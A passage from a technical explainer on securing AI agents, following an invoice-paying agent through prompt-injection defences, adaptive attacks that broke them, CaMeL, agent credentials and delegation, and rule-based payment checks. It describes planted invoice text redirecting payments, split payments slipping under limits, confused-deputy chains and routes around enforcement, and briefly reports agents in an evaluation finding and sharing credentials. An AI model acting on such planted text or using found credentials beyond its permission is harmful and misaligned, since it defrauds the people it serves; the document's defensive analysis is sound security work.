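The gaps in these controls matter most when something has misled the model. Training the model to ignore planted instructions makes this less likely, but the model still receives both the manager's request and the invoice as text, and it learns only a tendency, based on examples of past attacks. An attacker can keep trying new wordings until one falls outside what those examples taught.

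In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks (attempts by the user to get forbidden output from the model). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, often on a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, revising each attempt based on how the defence had responded to earlier ones. They broke all 12 defences, most with success rates above 90%.

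One of the defences was Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The reported success rate of attacks against it was 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, messaging, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. Under adaptive attack, the rate was 96%. For two defences that add reminders or markings to the prompt, the rate rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. More than 90% of attacks succeeded against three of the four filters, which are separate models that screen text for attacks, and 71% succeeded against the fourth, PIGuard.

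The researchers had ample computing resources and, when attacking the filters, could see each filter's confidence score, whereas a thief who e-mails invoices learns only whether the money arrives. The rates therefore show what a determined attacker can achieve, not what a typical one will. But if the company uses a widely sold product, the thief can buy a copy and practise on it.

Filters also block legitimate work. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested the PIGuard filter on DeepSeek-v4-Pro. It reduced the success rate of fixed attacks to zero, but the agent completed only 54.4% of ordinary tasks, down from 89.5%. Attacks generated for the test still succeeded 8.2% of the time overall and 13.2% of the time on banking tasks.

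A large public competition tested how models fare without added defences. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran it with CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and several model developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios for a share of $40,000. Each attacker controlled one piece of text, such as an e-mail or a file. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a specified harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply to the user.

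Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. No model resisted every attack, and success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate was 4.8% in scenarios where the agent called tools, as the invoice agent does, compared with 3.1% for operating a screen and 2.5% for coding. The correlation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack was weak and not statistically significant.

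Even a 0.5% success rate is high if the thief can keep trying. If he sends 100 invoices and each has an independent 0.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 39%. A real thief would probably do worse on each attempt, because the competitors could read the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for attacks that get a single exchange with the agent, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. But successes kept accumulating at a roughly steady pace, with no sign that the competitors were running out of ideas.

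The models in that competition date from 2025. Gray Swan has repeated it several times since, most recently in August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Some newer models have done much better in other tests. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. No attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, and 0.09% succeeded with auto mode off. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rate was 19% with full access and 5.8% with OpenAI's own automatic reviewer. But the testers had tuned their attacks on an older Claude model and did not adapt them to the models in the comparison. The 12 broken defences also had low attack success rates against attacks of that kind.

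### CaMeL

Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training is not enough and that the system around an agent must also be designed to protect it. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) is a 2025 design of this kind. It assumes that a model may follow instructions planted in the text it reads, so it prevents any model that has read untrusted content, such as an invoice, from deciding which actions to take. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, sets out the steps.

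A privileged model reads the manager's request, but never an invoice. It writes the whole plan in advance as a short program, which for invoice 417 might look like this:

```
invoice  = read_invoice(417)
supplier = quarantined_model("Who sent this?", invoice)
amount   = quarantined_model("What is the total?", invoice)
account  = look_up_account(supplier)
pay(supplier, account, amount)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a model, runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the program needs a fact from the invoice, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value. The interpreter labels each value with its source and who may read it, and tracks which values depend on which others. Before every tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that receives the call, its arguments and their labels, and allows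 or denies it.

The thief's hidden sentence now reaches only the quarantined model. It can't add a payment, because the plan already exists, and it can't change the account number, because the plan takes that from the supplier list. If the plan had copied the account number from the invoice instead, a policy could refuse any account number labelled as coming from there. The sentence could still make the quarantined model report the wrong total, so a separate policy should check the amount, for example against the purchase order. Planted text can also influence which branch of a plan the interpreter follows. If the plan is to pay urgent invoices today and queue the rest, the thief can write "urgent" to be paid today. CaMeL's separation also doesn't prevent the split payment of $9,600, because the privileged model itself writes the plan with two payments of $4,800.

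*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the injections in AgentDojo "while maintaining comparable task performance". Later work confirms the security result but finds a larger drop in task performance. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided AgentDojo's tools among small teams of agents and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it. For GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. On a second benchmark of 112 multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. If the invoice agent's completion rate fell by similar amounts, people would have to handle three or four more of its 20 invoices each day.

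Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies, so their attack figures measure only how well it protects the plan. The invoice company most needs protection against a false account number or amount in a payment the plan already includes, and the researchers didn't test how well policies would provide it.

The few attacks that still succeeded did so because one agent copied untrusted text into its message to another, which treated the whole message as a trusted instruction. This happened even though each agent was secure by itself, so a company that has one agent read invoices and another pay them can't rely on running CaMeL in each. Peters-Gill and colleagues prevented this by sending instructions and data between agents separately. No attacks then succeeded, but the task completion rate on the second benchmark fell by another 3.2 points. Ilia Shumailov, one of the researchers,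 also worked on the original CaMeL, so this is not a fully independent check.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), who are outside that group, report less favourable results in *AgentDyn*. They point out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after it sees something new. A typical task is to pay the bill in a given file, which takes two predictable calls. They wrote 60 tasks that all require replanning and that include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page that asks the user to log in first. CaMeL completed far fewer of these tasks, because its planner has to fix the plan before it has seen any such page. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the design to agents that operate a screen, but the planner still writes the complete plan, with branches for what might appear, before the agent starts.

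A routine invoice from Harbour Paper is much like the bill in AgentDojo. An invoice with the line "see the credit note on our website" is closer to the tasks in AgentDyn, and an agent under CaMeL would often have to leave that invoice to a person.

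## Agent identity and delegated authority

Sandboxes and approval prompts work on the company's own computers. The bank receives only the agent's request and a credential, meaning the password, key or token meant to show who is asking. The credential therefore determines how well the bank can record, limit or refuse the agent's actions.

### Borrowed passwords and shared keys

If an invoice agent logs in with a finance manager's password, the bank records the agent's payments as hers and applies her payment limit, because it sets limits per login. To shut the agent out, the company has to change her password, which also interrupts her work. A shared API key, a fixed string that a program sends in place of a password, causes the same problems. If five programs use one key, nobody can tell from the log which one made a payment, and cancelling the key stops all five.

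The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, considers agents logging in with people's credentials the most pressing security threat to agents. Its *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) reports that private equity firms have let AI assistants log in to e-mail and document systems as partners of the firm, and that insurers have agents deciding claims while logged in as human adjusters. The reports came from the Foundation's members, and the Foundation names no firms, so they show that the practice exists but not how common it is. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, describes credential sharing as common and adds that keys often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs.

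Agents themselves can find such credentials. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They found Hugging Face credentials that worked and shared access information with one another, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*.

### An identity for the running program

The usual remedy starts by giving the program its own name and a way to prove it without a stored password. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for this, and both NIST and the OpenID Foundation consider it a good basis for agents.

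SPIRE, the best-known software that implements SPIFFE, would handle the invoice agent roughly as follows. An administrator registers a rule that any program running from a particular container image under a particular user account gets the name `spiffe://company.example/invoice-agent`. When the agent's program starts, it contacts a small helper program on the same machine. The helper identifies the calling process, its image and its account using information from the operating system, not from the program itself, and compares them with the rule. If they match, the program receives a private key and a matching certificate, which names the agent and is signed by a central server.

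By default, a SPIRE certificate lasts an hour, and the helper replaces it before it expires. Over 90 days the agent would use at least 2,160 certificates, and a key stolen from a backup the next morning would be useless because its certificate would have expired. But the helper relies on information from the operating system, so anyone who controls the machine can pass another program off as the invoice agent. Preventing this requires hardware proof of what is running.

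### A token that names the agent and the manager

The certificate establishes which program is calling, but not what it may do or for whom. OAuth, the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens, covers this with access tokens. An authorization server, which the company runs, issues them. The finance manager logs in to this server herself and agrees to let the agent make payments on her behalf. The agent then presents its own certificate together with evidence of her consent, and receives a signed token with contents like these:

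```
Issuer:    the company's authorization server
Subject:   finance manager
Actor:     invoice agent
Audience:  the bank's payment service
Scope:     create payments
Expires:   10:05
```

The subject is the person whose authority the agent uses, and the actor is the program using it. The bank verifies the issuer's signature, then checks that the token is meant for its own payment service, that the scope covers the request and that it is not yet 10:05. The bank can log both names, and the company can revoke the actor's access without affecting the manager's login. AWS documents a similar arrangement in which the token carries the user's details to other services, so the agent never holds the user's credentials.

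The OpenID Foundation calls this "on-behalf-of" pattern a starting point and says that current implementations often lack the detail agents need. The permission "create payments", for example, covers both $4,800 to Harbour Paper and $480,000 to anyone. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a token include specifics such as a maximum amount and the recipient's account number. The authorization server has to take that number from the supplier list. If it copies the number from the agent's request instead, the thief's hidden sentence can get his account number into the signed token.

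An ordinary access token is also a bearer token, so anyone who presents it can use it. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), another extension, ties the token to a key pair that the agent holds. The token contains a digest of the agent's public key, and with every request the agent signs a short note containing the address, the time and a number it uses only once. A thief who finds the token in a log can't produce the note without the agent's private key. NIST says DPoP can mitigate many cases of token theft. DPoP doesn't protect against prompt injection, because a misled agent still has its key and will sign the note for a wrong payment.

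These mechanisms suit companies better than consumers. A company can register its agents, but a shop or bank dealing with the public has little control over which agents its customers use. If a customer gives an agent their password, the shop or bank may not be able to tell the agent from a person. Work on credentials that would tie a consumer's agent to its owner is still in its early phases, according to NIST.

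### Passing less authority to a sub-agent

Delegation is passing limited authority from a person or agent to another agent. Suppose the invoice agent delegates to a sub-agent, the reader, which opens each invoice and extracts the supplier, total and account number. The reader needs access to one invoice at a time and should not be able to pay anybody.

The invoice agent holds a separate token for the company's document store, with the scope "read invoices". It sends this token to the authorization server, along with a short signed identity document from the reader, and asks for a narrower token in exchange:

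```
Subject:   finance manager
Actor:     invoice reader, acting for invoice agent
Audience:  the company's document store
Scope:     read invoice 417
Expires:   10:02
```

The reader never holds the broader token. If the hidden sentence causes it to request a payment, the bank will refuse because its token is meant for a different service and has no payment scope. The manager's access to the payroll files is never part of the delegation chain.

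RFC 8693, the OAuth standard for exchanging tokens, allows each exchange to narrow the token's authority but doesn't require it. Unless the company configures its authorization server to refuse requests for more authority than the original token carried, authority can grow with each exchange. The OpenID Foundation gives the example of one agent with access to e-mail and another with access to financial systems, where anything that can impersonate both agents has access to both.

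The Foundation also says that existing token formats "do not cleanly represent" a long chain of delegation, so the last service may see only the last agent. This is slightly too strong, because RFC 8693 lets a token list earlier actors, as the reader's token does. But under the standard, the earlier names are for information only, and services must not base access decisions on them. The document store can log that the reader works for the invoice agent, but it can't use this field to enforce a rule that only the invoice agent's helpers may open invoices. A newer specification, Transaction Tokens, is meant to carry the context of the original request through the whole chain. According to the Foundation, it was not yet widely implemented in March 2026.

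An attacker can get around even perfect narrowing. The reader can report the thief's account number as the one on the invoice, and the invoice agent, which has authority to pay, can then pay into that account. Security specialists call this a confused deputy, meaning a program with authority that acts on behalf of someone who has none. It resembles the failure that Peters-Gill and colleagues found between agents using CaMeL, where one agent trusted text that another had copied from an attacker.

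OAuth also assumes that one person grants access to one program, which does not fit an agent that serves a group. If the invoice agent takes requests from a chat channel of twelve accounts staff with different payment limits, the company has to decide whose limit applies. The lowest limit is the cautious choice, but it could stop the manager from using the agent for payments she is allowed to make. The Foundation says that current frameworks have no way to combine several people's permissions.

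### Withdrawing a credential

Suppose the manager learns at 10:01 that the agent has been paying a thief, and she wants it shut off. An administrator has to cancel the agent's current token and delete its registration rule so that it gets no new certificates. The agent could still use its existing certificate to get another token, so the administrator also has to tell the authorization server to issue it no new ones and cancel any refresh token. A refresh token is a longer-lived credential that a program exchanges for new access tokens without asking the user again. The OpenID Foundation warns that agents may still hold active refresh tokens after they finish their work.

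Even after the company cancels the access token from 10:00, the bank will keep accepting it until 10:05 unless it learns of the cancellation, because it checks the token using only the issuer's public key and the clock. The bank can query the authorization server about each token as it arrives, which OAuth calls introspection. Cancellation then takes effect at the next request, although a bank that saves answers for ten minutes to reduce traffic can be ten minutes behind. With introspection, payments also stop whenever the company's server is down. Alternatively, the company's server can notify the bank as soon as it cancels a token. The Foundation points to its own Shared Signals Framework, a standard format for such notices.

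A certification authority can publish a signed list of the certificates it has withdrawn, or answer queries about individual certificates. A service that downloads the list once a day may accept a withdrawn certificate for up to a day. Web browsers have often accepted a certificate when a status query got no answer, so an attacker who could block the query could keep using a withdrawn certificate.

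Most designs avoid these difficulties by making credentials expire quickly, so the company only has to stop renewing them. The longest possible delay is then the credential's remaining life. If the agent spreads its 200 calls over an eight-hour day, it makes 25 an hour, so after the manager's decision it could make about two more calls with a five-minute token and up to 25 with a one-hour token. The Foundation recommends lifetimes of minutes for most agent operations, but its members have seen tokens in production that last four months. If the invoice agent received one of these on day 1, the token would still be valid for a month after the 90-day job ended.

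A short lifetime limits how long a stolen token works, but a thief's program could still send hundreds of payment requests in five minutes. The bank should therefore probably also query the authorization server for every payment request. At 20 invoices a day, the extra traffic is negligible.

Cancelling the invoice agent's token doesn't automatically cancel the one it obtained for the reader, because RFC 8693 treats the two tokens as separate once the exchange is complete. The reader's token expires after two minutes, so it won't stay valid for long after the cancellation unless someone keeps renewing it.

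A TechRadar opinion piece by a Mitiga executive criticises incident guidance that NIST and two other US agencies published in October 2026. The guidance names four layers to monitor: the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network. But it leaves out the identities, OAuth grants and tokens through which a deployed agent acts. This may be because the agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, but a company running an invoice agent would need to monitor those too.

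### NIST's design tenets

On 27 October, NIST set out ten tenets for identity systems that manage business and consumer agents. Booth (2026) presents them in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, written with two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of the research organisation MITRE. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the tenets. Every agent should have its own identity, separate from those of the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be involved when the risks are higher. The system should separate what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try, and should record its actions in a trail that the agent can't alter.

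SPIFFE and OAuth already provide much of what the invoice agent needs, including its own name, a link to the manager, narrow scopes and expiry. They don't provide the tamper-evident trail, and a token with the scope "create payments" is a poor substitute for a rule that checks each payment. NIST intends the tenets to work together. For example, stopping a confused deputy requires delegation, least privilege, a policy kept separate from the agent, and access decisions that are always the same for the same facts.

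The tenets are goals, and NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet meet all of them. It plans to test example systems with commercial products and publish a practice guide. The decision to build on existing standards seems to have majority support. In Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, NIST's Ryan Galluzzo says the community is divided, with more people wanting to evolve those standards than replace them.

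### Which issuers to trust

The bank can verify a token only if it knows the public key of the company's authorization server and has reason to trust that server. The OpenID Foundation argues that many agent risks come from poor management of this trust, which it calls failures of trust governance, rather than from token formats or encryption. Its examples are improvised allowlists, unsigned service descriptions, manually registered keys and unreliable ways of withdrawing trust.

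For example, the invoice company might e-mail its public key to the bank, where a clerk adds it to a list. A thief can send a convincing e-mail with his own key. If the clerk accepts it, the thief can issue tokens that name the finance manager and the invoice agent, and every signature will be valid, however good the token format is.

The Foundation proposes a "trust fabric" and offers its own standard, OpenID Federation, as one way to build it. The bank would choose a trust anchor, such as a banking association, whose public key it already has. The association signs a statement that gives the company's key and limits what the company's server may issue, for example to tokens for the company's own accounts. The company publishes a signed description of its server. When a token arrives from a new customer, the bank's software collects these documents, verifies each signature up to the association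 and applies the limits. The company can change its key by publishing a new signed description, without anyone having to edit a list. If any check fails, the software must refuse the request rather than fall back on an old key or a manual list.

This would stop the thief's e-mail, but it relies on the association, which could vouch for the wrong company just as a certification authority can issue the wrong certificate. The Foundation cites cable modems, among other examples, to support its claim that the approach scales. Modem manufacturers issue device certificates, and network operators decide which modems may join and can withdraw keys across a whole fleet. The invoice company, its bank and its suppliers have no common operator, so somebody would have to persuade them all to accept the same anchors.

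The Foundation's own evidence also points to problems other than governance. Its most important recommendation is that agents stop borrowing people's credentials, which a company can do without federation. It also reports gaps in the formats, such as poor handling of long delegation chains. The governance argument is most convincing for agents that deal with other organisations. Inside one company, where an administrator already controls the authorization server and the list of agents, separate identities and short-lived credentials would probably bring most of the benefit.

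### Changes behind a valid credential

All three versions of the Harbour Paper payment could carry a valid token. The token would correctly show that the invoice agent was acting for the finance manager at 10:03 with permission to create payments, but it would not record the hidden sentence, the backdoor or the decision to split $9,600 in two.

The OpenID Foundation distinguishes five things that security assessments often treat as a single agent identity. For the invoice agent, they are roughly the program's code, the copy running today, its context (the prompt and other settings that shape its behaviour), the holder of the credential and the manager the agent acts for. The SPIFFE certificate identifies the running copy, and also the code if the registration rule includes a digest of it. The token identifies the credential holder and the manager. The Foundation says existing identity frameworks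 have no way to represent the context, even though two agents with the same model but different prompts may behave in fundamentally different ways.

On day 40, the model's supplier might replace it with a new version, and somebody in accounts might add a line to the prompt saying that e-mails from suppliers are a reliable source of account numbers. If the model runs on its supplier's servers and the prompt sits in a database, neither change alters the program's image. The next certificate therefore has the same name, and the bank still accepts the next token. The Kantara Initiative, an industry group that works on digital identity, uses the term "identity drift" for a related problem, in which an agent's capabilities change while its authorisation stays the same.

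Tools can change in the same way. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server sends the agent a description of each tool, which the model reads to decide how to use it. The Foundation describes demonstrations in which a server offering a random fact of the day was harmless at first but later changed to steal data or manipulate other tools. The agent's credential remains valid throughout. A certificate that included a digest of the agent's tools could expose the change, but only if somebody decided that a changed tool should invalidate the certificate.

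The Foundation considers it unresolved whether an updated agent should keep its identity or receive a new one. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), the concept paper that began its project in February, asks the related question of what information an agent's identity must include. If every change to the prompt produced a new identity, the company might need the bank's approval again after fixing a typo. If the identity never changed, the bank's approval from day 1 would still apply on day 90 to an agent with a different model, prompt and tools.

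## Checking each action against rules outside the model

A token with the scope "create payments" lets the invoice agent pay any amount to anyone. To enforce the finance manager's four lines, the company needs a policy enforcement point between the agent and the bank. A hidden sentence in an invoice can still influence what the model requests, but a payment goes out only if it satisfies the written rules.

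### From request to decision

Suppose the agent requests a payment of $4,800 to Harbour Paper. The enforcement point holds the call and converts it to a standard set of fields, such as the account number, amount and invoice number. It then looks up any facts the policy needs that aren't in the request, such as whether the supplier list includes that account number. A policy engine checks the fields and facts against the policy, and the enforcement point forwards the payment to the bank, refuses it or holds it for a person to review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats this third outcome as what distinguishes controlling actions from ordinary access control, because a lawful payment may still be large enough to need a human decision.

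The facts must come from a source other than the agent, since a misled model would mark the thief's account as being on the list. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) warns that without a reliable source of facts, a check either refuses too much or relies on information "produced by the very model it governs".

Surapani and colleagues compare six places for the check: beside the model, in the software that runs the agent, in a wrapper around each tool, at a gateway in front of the tool's server, at the edge of the sandbox, and in the service itself. A check near the model has access to the manager's request and the invoice, but calls can bypass it more easily. The bank's own check is hard to avoid, but the bank often receives only a credential and a payment, so it can't detect that the account number came from white text on a white background.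 They therefore recommend checks in several places.

### The invoice policy as a rule

Cedar and Rego are two languages for writing such policies. In Cedar, the manager's four lines could look like this, where `&&` means "and" and `||` means "or":

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"invoice-agent",
  action == Action::"pay",
  resource == Account::"company-main"
) when {
  context.payee_account_on_supplier_list &&
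  context.days_since_issue < 90 &&
  (context.amount_cents <= 500000 || context.approved_by_person)
};
```

Cedar refuses anything that no rule permits, so the manager doesn't have to list forbidden actions. Three payments on day 12, none of which anyone has approved yet, come out as follows:

| Payment | Account on the list? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| $4,800 to Harbour Paper's usual account | Yes | Allow |
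| $4,800 to the thief's account, in Harbour Paper's name | No | Refuse |
| $9,600 to Harbour Paper's usual account | Yes | Ask a person |

Cedar only allows or denies, so the enforcement point needs a way to distinguish the third payment from the second. It can evaluate each denied payment again as if a person had approved it. The $9,600 payment would then pass, so the enforcement point sends it to the approver. The thief's payment would still fail, so it never reaches a tired approver who might approve it without checking.

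Some companies have no complete list of supplier accounts for such a rule to check against. *AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) instead tracks where the recipient in a payment request came from. The policy writer marks some sources as trusted, and the program refuses a recipient that appears only in untrusted text, such as an invoice. The paper's sample banking rule also issues a token that lasts 30 seconds and covers one call, so approval for one payment gives the agent little authority to make another.

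Converting a long policy into rules by hand is slow. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) notes that earlier researchers had hand-coded only 23 of the 88 rules in a policy for medical-records agents, and uses an automatic translator to cover more of them. But a language model that translates policies can produce rules that don't work. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) found structural defects in 37% of 79 candidate rules from an airline's policy and 13% of 53 from a retailer's. For example, an instruction to authenticate the user before any action became a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two tools that perform the login.

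Ordinary software caught these defects by comparing each rule with the definitions of the tools. It can't catch a rule that works as written but has the wrong effect. During development, one of Yu and colleagues' rules blocked 95.9% of the calls it covered in runs where the agent had completed its task. They found the problem by replaying recorded runs through the rules. The finance manager could replay last quarter's payments before switching on a new rule.

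### Why the standard form matters

The $5,000 rule works only if the enforcement point recognises payments. The agent might call the bank's payment tool, or it might open the bank's website, fill in a form and click "Confirm". Either way the money moves, but a rule that checks only calls to the payment tool will miss the click.

Wang (2026), in *CAVA* (Canonical Action Verification and Attestation), converts both requests into the same kind of record. Its fields include the tool, the operation, the risk category, the systems affected, the target and whether anyone can reverse the action. CAVA then computes a fingerprint:

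```
F(a) = H(canon(C(a)))
```

Here a is the raw request, C(a) is the standard record, canon writes selected fields in a fixed order, and H is a hash function.

CAVA ties each approval to this fingerprint. Suppose the manager approves a request that appears on her screen as "Pay Harbour Paper, invoice 417". If the approval is tied only to that description, the agent can then send a payment with a different account number. Under CAVA, the enforcement point computes the fingerprint of the payment about to run and refuses the payment unless its fingerprint matches the one she approved.

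What an approval covers depends on which fields go into the fingerprint. CAVA's basic record has a field for the target, such as an account, but no separate field for an amount. If the fingerprint left out the amount, an approval for a $9,600 payment would also cover a $96,000 payment to the same account. If it included the tool name, making the same payment through the website would need a second approval. A company would probably want the fingerprint to include the account, amount, currency and invoice number, but not the tool name. It should also make each approval valid only once, because a repeat of the same payment has the same fingerprint.

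Wang tested CAVA on 96 scenarios expanded into 384 variants, and it scored 100% on all nine measures. Wang wrote both the system and the test cases, and the two methods CAVA beat were very simple ones that matched either the exact text of a request or its first words. Wang calls the scores regression evidence for this set of cases, not a claim about all business systems. CAVA's known gaps include handling private scripts whose names hide what they do and single commands that perform several actions.

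*AgentTrust* (2026), a similar checker for agents' commands, also has to undo any disguises in a command before its rules can match it. After a patch to its rules, it gave the right verdict in 96.7% of 630 scenarios.

### Facts signed by institutions

The rule will allow the theft if a clerk has already put the thief's account number on the supplier list. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes that independent institutions vouch for the facts behind a decision. The proposal is based on how societies already control powerful people. A doctor who prescribes a controlled drug needs a valid licence, a patient record and an interaction check, each from a separate authority, and nobody has to monitor the doctor's reasoning.

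Under this proposal, the agent plans freely but cannot itself carry out designated high-risk actions. For the $9,600 payment, it would declare the payment to a central program, the hub, which returns a random identifier and a list of the evidence it needs. The agent might then collect three signed statements: one from Harbour Paper's bank confirming that the account belongs to Harbour Paper, one from the warehouse system confirming that the paper arrived, and one from the approval system confirming that a person agreed. Each signature also covers the identifier and an expiry time.

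The hub verifies the signatures, rejects any statement that has expired or carries a different identifier, and checks that none is missing. It then runs a Cedar rule over the signed facts. If the rule permits the payment, the hub either makes it or gives the agent a narrowly scoped token to make it. The agent carries the statements but can't forge them, because it doesn't hold the institutions' keys.

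The decision is deterministic, meaning that the same facts and the same rule always produce the same answer, including any wrong answer that a bad rule gives. An auditor with the recorded inputs can repeat the decision and should get the same result, which isn't guaranteed with a language model's judgement.

The identifier ties a statement to a request, but the statement also needs to specify what the institution checked. In Salfeld-Nebgen's software example, the testing service signs a statement that the tests passed, but the statement doesn't identify the version of the software. If Harbour Paper's bank signed only "account verified", a misled agent might ask the bank to verify the right account and then pay a different one. The statement should therefore include the account number, and the rule should compare that number with the one in the payment.

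Salfeld-Nebgen also acknowledges that the hub can verify who signed a statement but not whether it is true. The proposal has a proof-of-concept implementation and worked examples, but the paper reports no tests of how well it stops attacks. Collecting several statements for each action takes time, so the design suits a $9,600 payment better than the agent's 200 daily calls.

### Test results and cost

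Evaluating a rule takes almost no time. The Open Agent Trust Stack (OATS) is a specification for securing agents, and ThirdKey AI's announcement of a new version, *OATS v1.3.0*, reports that its Cedar check adds 30 to 95 microseconds per call. At most, that would add 1.7 seconds in total to the invoice agent's 18,000 calls over 90 days. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) measured averages of 5 to 15 microseconds with a simulated agent, and *AgentWall* (2026) measured 0.2 milliseconds. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a slower median of 53 milliseconds for an online service, or about 16 minutes for all 18,000 calls, excluding network time. All these timings come from the systems' own developers.

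The security results for OATS also come from its vendor, ThirdKey AI. In 874 adversarial runs with nine language models, the company's software refused 263 forbidden tool calls and let none through. In a separate comparison, none of 560 attacks escaped the software, while 88% to 98% escaped from ordinary Python programs, including ones in Docker containers. That comparison shows that a container can't replace checking actions, but it doesn't show that OATS is better than other rule checkers.

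OATS did less well against attacks in the content of a field, which it screens by matching patterns. GPT-5 got past the screening about 16% of the time, compared with 1% to 4% for six other models, according to *Open Agent Trust Stack (OATS)* (2026). Outside auditors reported 5 critical and 7 high-severity findings in ThirdKey AI's software, and the company says it responded with a new release. But a code audit doesn't reproduce the attack results, and ThirdKey AI says no one has yet built a second, independent implementation of the specification.

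Uchibeke reports results from a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. They succeeded in 74.6% of attempts under a permissive policy and in none of 879 attempts under the strictest one. But the paper describes the strictest policy as giving the agent no capabilities and a spending limit of $0, and a program that refused every payment would also have blocked all 879. Uchibeke founded the company that runs the contest and develops the software.

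Independent tests are rare. The closest is Yu and colleagues' rerun of Progent, a system built by another group. Progent uses a language model to write rules for each task and ordinary software to enforce them. In the rerun on AgentDojo's banking tasks, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 46.5% to 5.6%, but the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 79.2% to 62.5%. Progent's developers had reported a 1.0% attack success rate and a three-point drop in task completion across AgentDojo. The rerun used a smaller open model and only the banking tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

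Yu and colleagues have a competing system, and so a stake in the comparison, but they explain why the remaining attacks worked. Twelve of the 16 came from two tasks, including "pay the bill, like last month". That request doesn't name an account, so a rule based only on the request can't determine who should get the money. Their own system takes its rules from the written policy, which allows payments only to people the user named or had paid before. With that system, no money reached the attacker's account, and the agent completed 70.8% of ordinary tasks.

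Blocking legitimate work probably matters more to a company than microseconds of delay. Yu and colleagues' system also blocked a genuine bill because the account number appeared only in the bill. If the invoice agent's completion rate also fell by about 8 percentage points, people would have to handle one or two more of its 20 invoices each day. But the test had only 16 ordinary tasks, so the measured drop could be due to chance.

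### How a payment can get past the rules

An enforcement point checks only the calls that reach it. If the agent finds the manager's bank password in a file and has a browser, it can pay the thief without triggering the rule. Uchibeke assumes that the agent's software calls the check every time, and Suresh and Gao assume that an attacker can't go around their interface. With OATS, software that skips the check doesn't compile, which guards against a developer's mistake but not a stolen password. It is safer to give the bank credential only to the enforcement point and block every other route to the bank.

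A limit can also disappear after the check. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a policy that allows an agent to send one summary to one person, and a system that converts it into a general permission to send mail. The mail server then correctly validates that permission and will deliver any message to any recipient. Zhou and Zhang propose testing what the credentials and checks allow, not only what the agent did. For the invoice agent, a tester would take the token issued for a $4,800 payment to Harbour Paper and try to use it to pay a different account.

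The facts may change between the check and the payment. Suppose the enforcement point allows a payment to Harbour Paper at 10:00, the company removes Harbour Paper from the list at 14:00 after a fraud warning, and the bank sends the day's payments at 17:00. Salfeld-Nebgen's expiry times shorten this gap but don't eliminate it. Cancelling the agent's credential at 14:00 wouldn't stop the payment, because the bank already has the request and would have to cancel the payment.

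The recipient can change too. If the agent pays a saved contact called "Harbour Paper", somebody could edit the contact's account number after the check. Zhou and Zhang cite a system called ZTAC that identifies the exact target before the decision and confirms that the action reaches the same target when it runs.

If the bank's reply never arrives, the payment may or may not have gone through, and a second attempt could pay the invoice twice. Payment software usually puts the same identifier on both attempts so that the bank can discard the duplicate. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may instead make a new plan, such as splitting the payment in two, and the new requests won't carry the old identifier. The enforcement point should treat invoice 417 as possibly paid until the bank confirms what happened.

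A harmful payment can satisfy the rules even when every call is checked and every fact is correct. The Cedar rule still allows both halves of the split $9,600 payment. Uchibeke and Salfeld-Nebgen both acknowledge this weakness in their designs. Fixing it requires limits on totals across several actions. In 8 of Yu and colleagues' 288 attack tests, the planted instruction led the agent to send money to someone the user had paid before, which the policy permitted. A dishonest supplier on the approved list could also bill the company $4,800 for paper it never sent.

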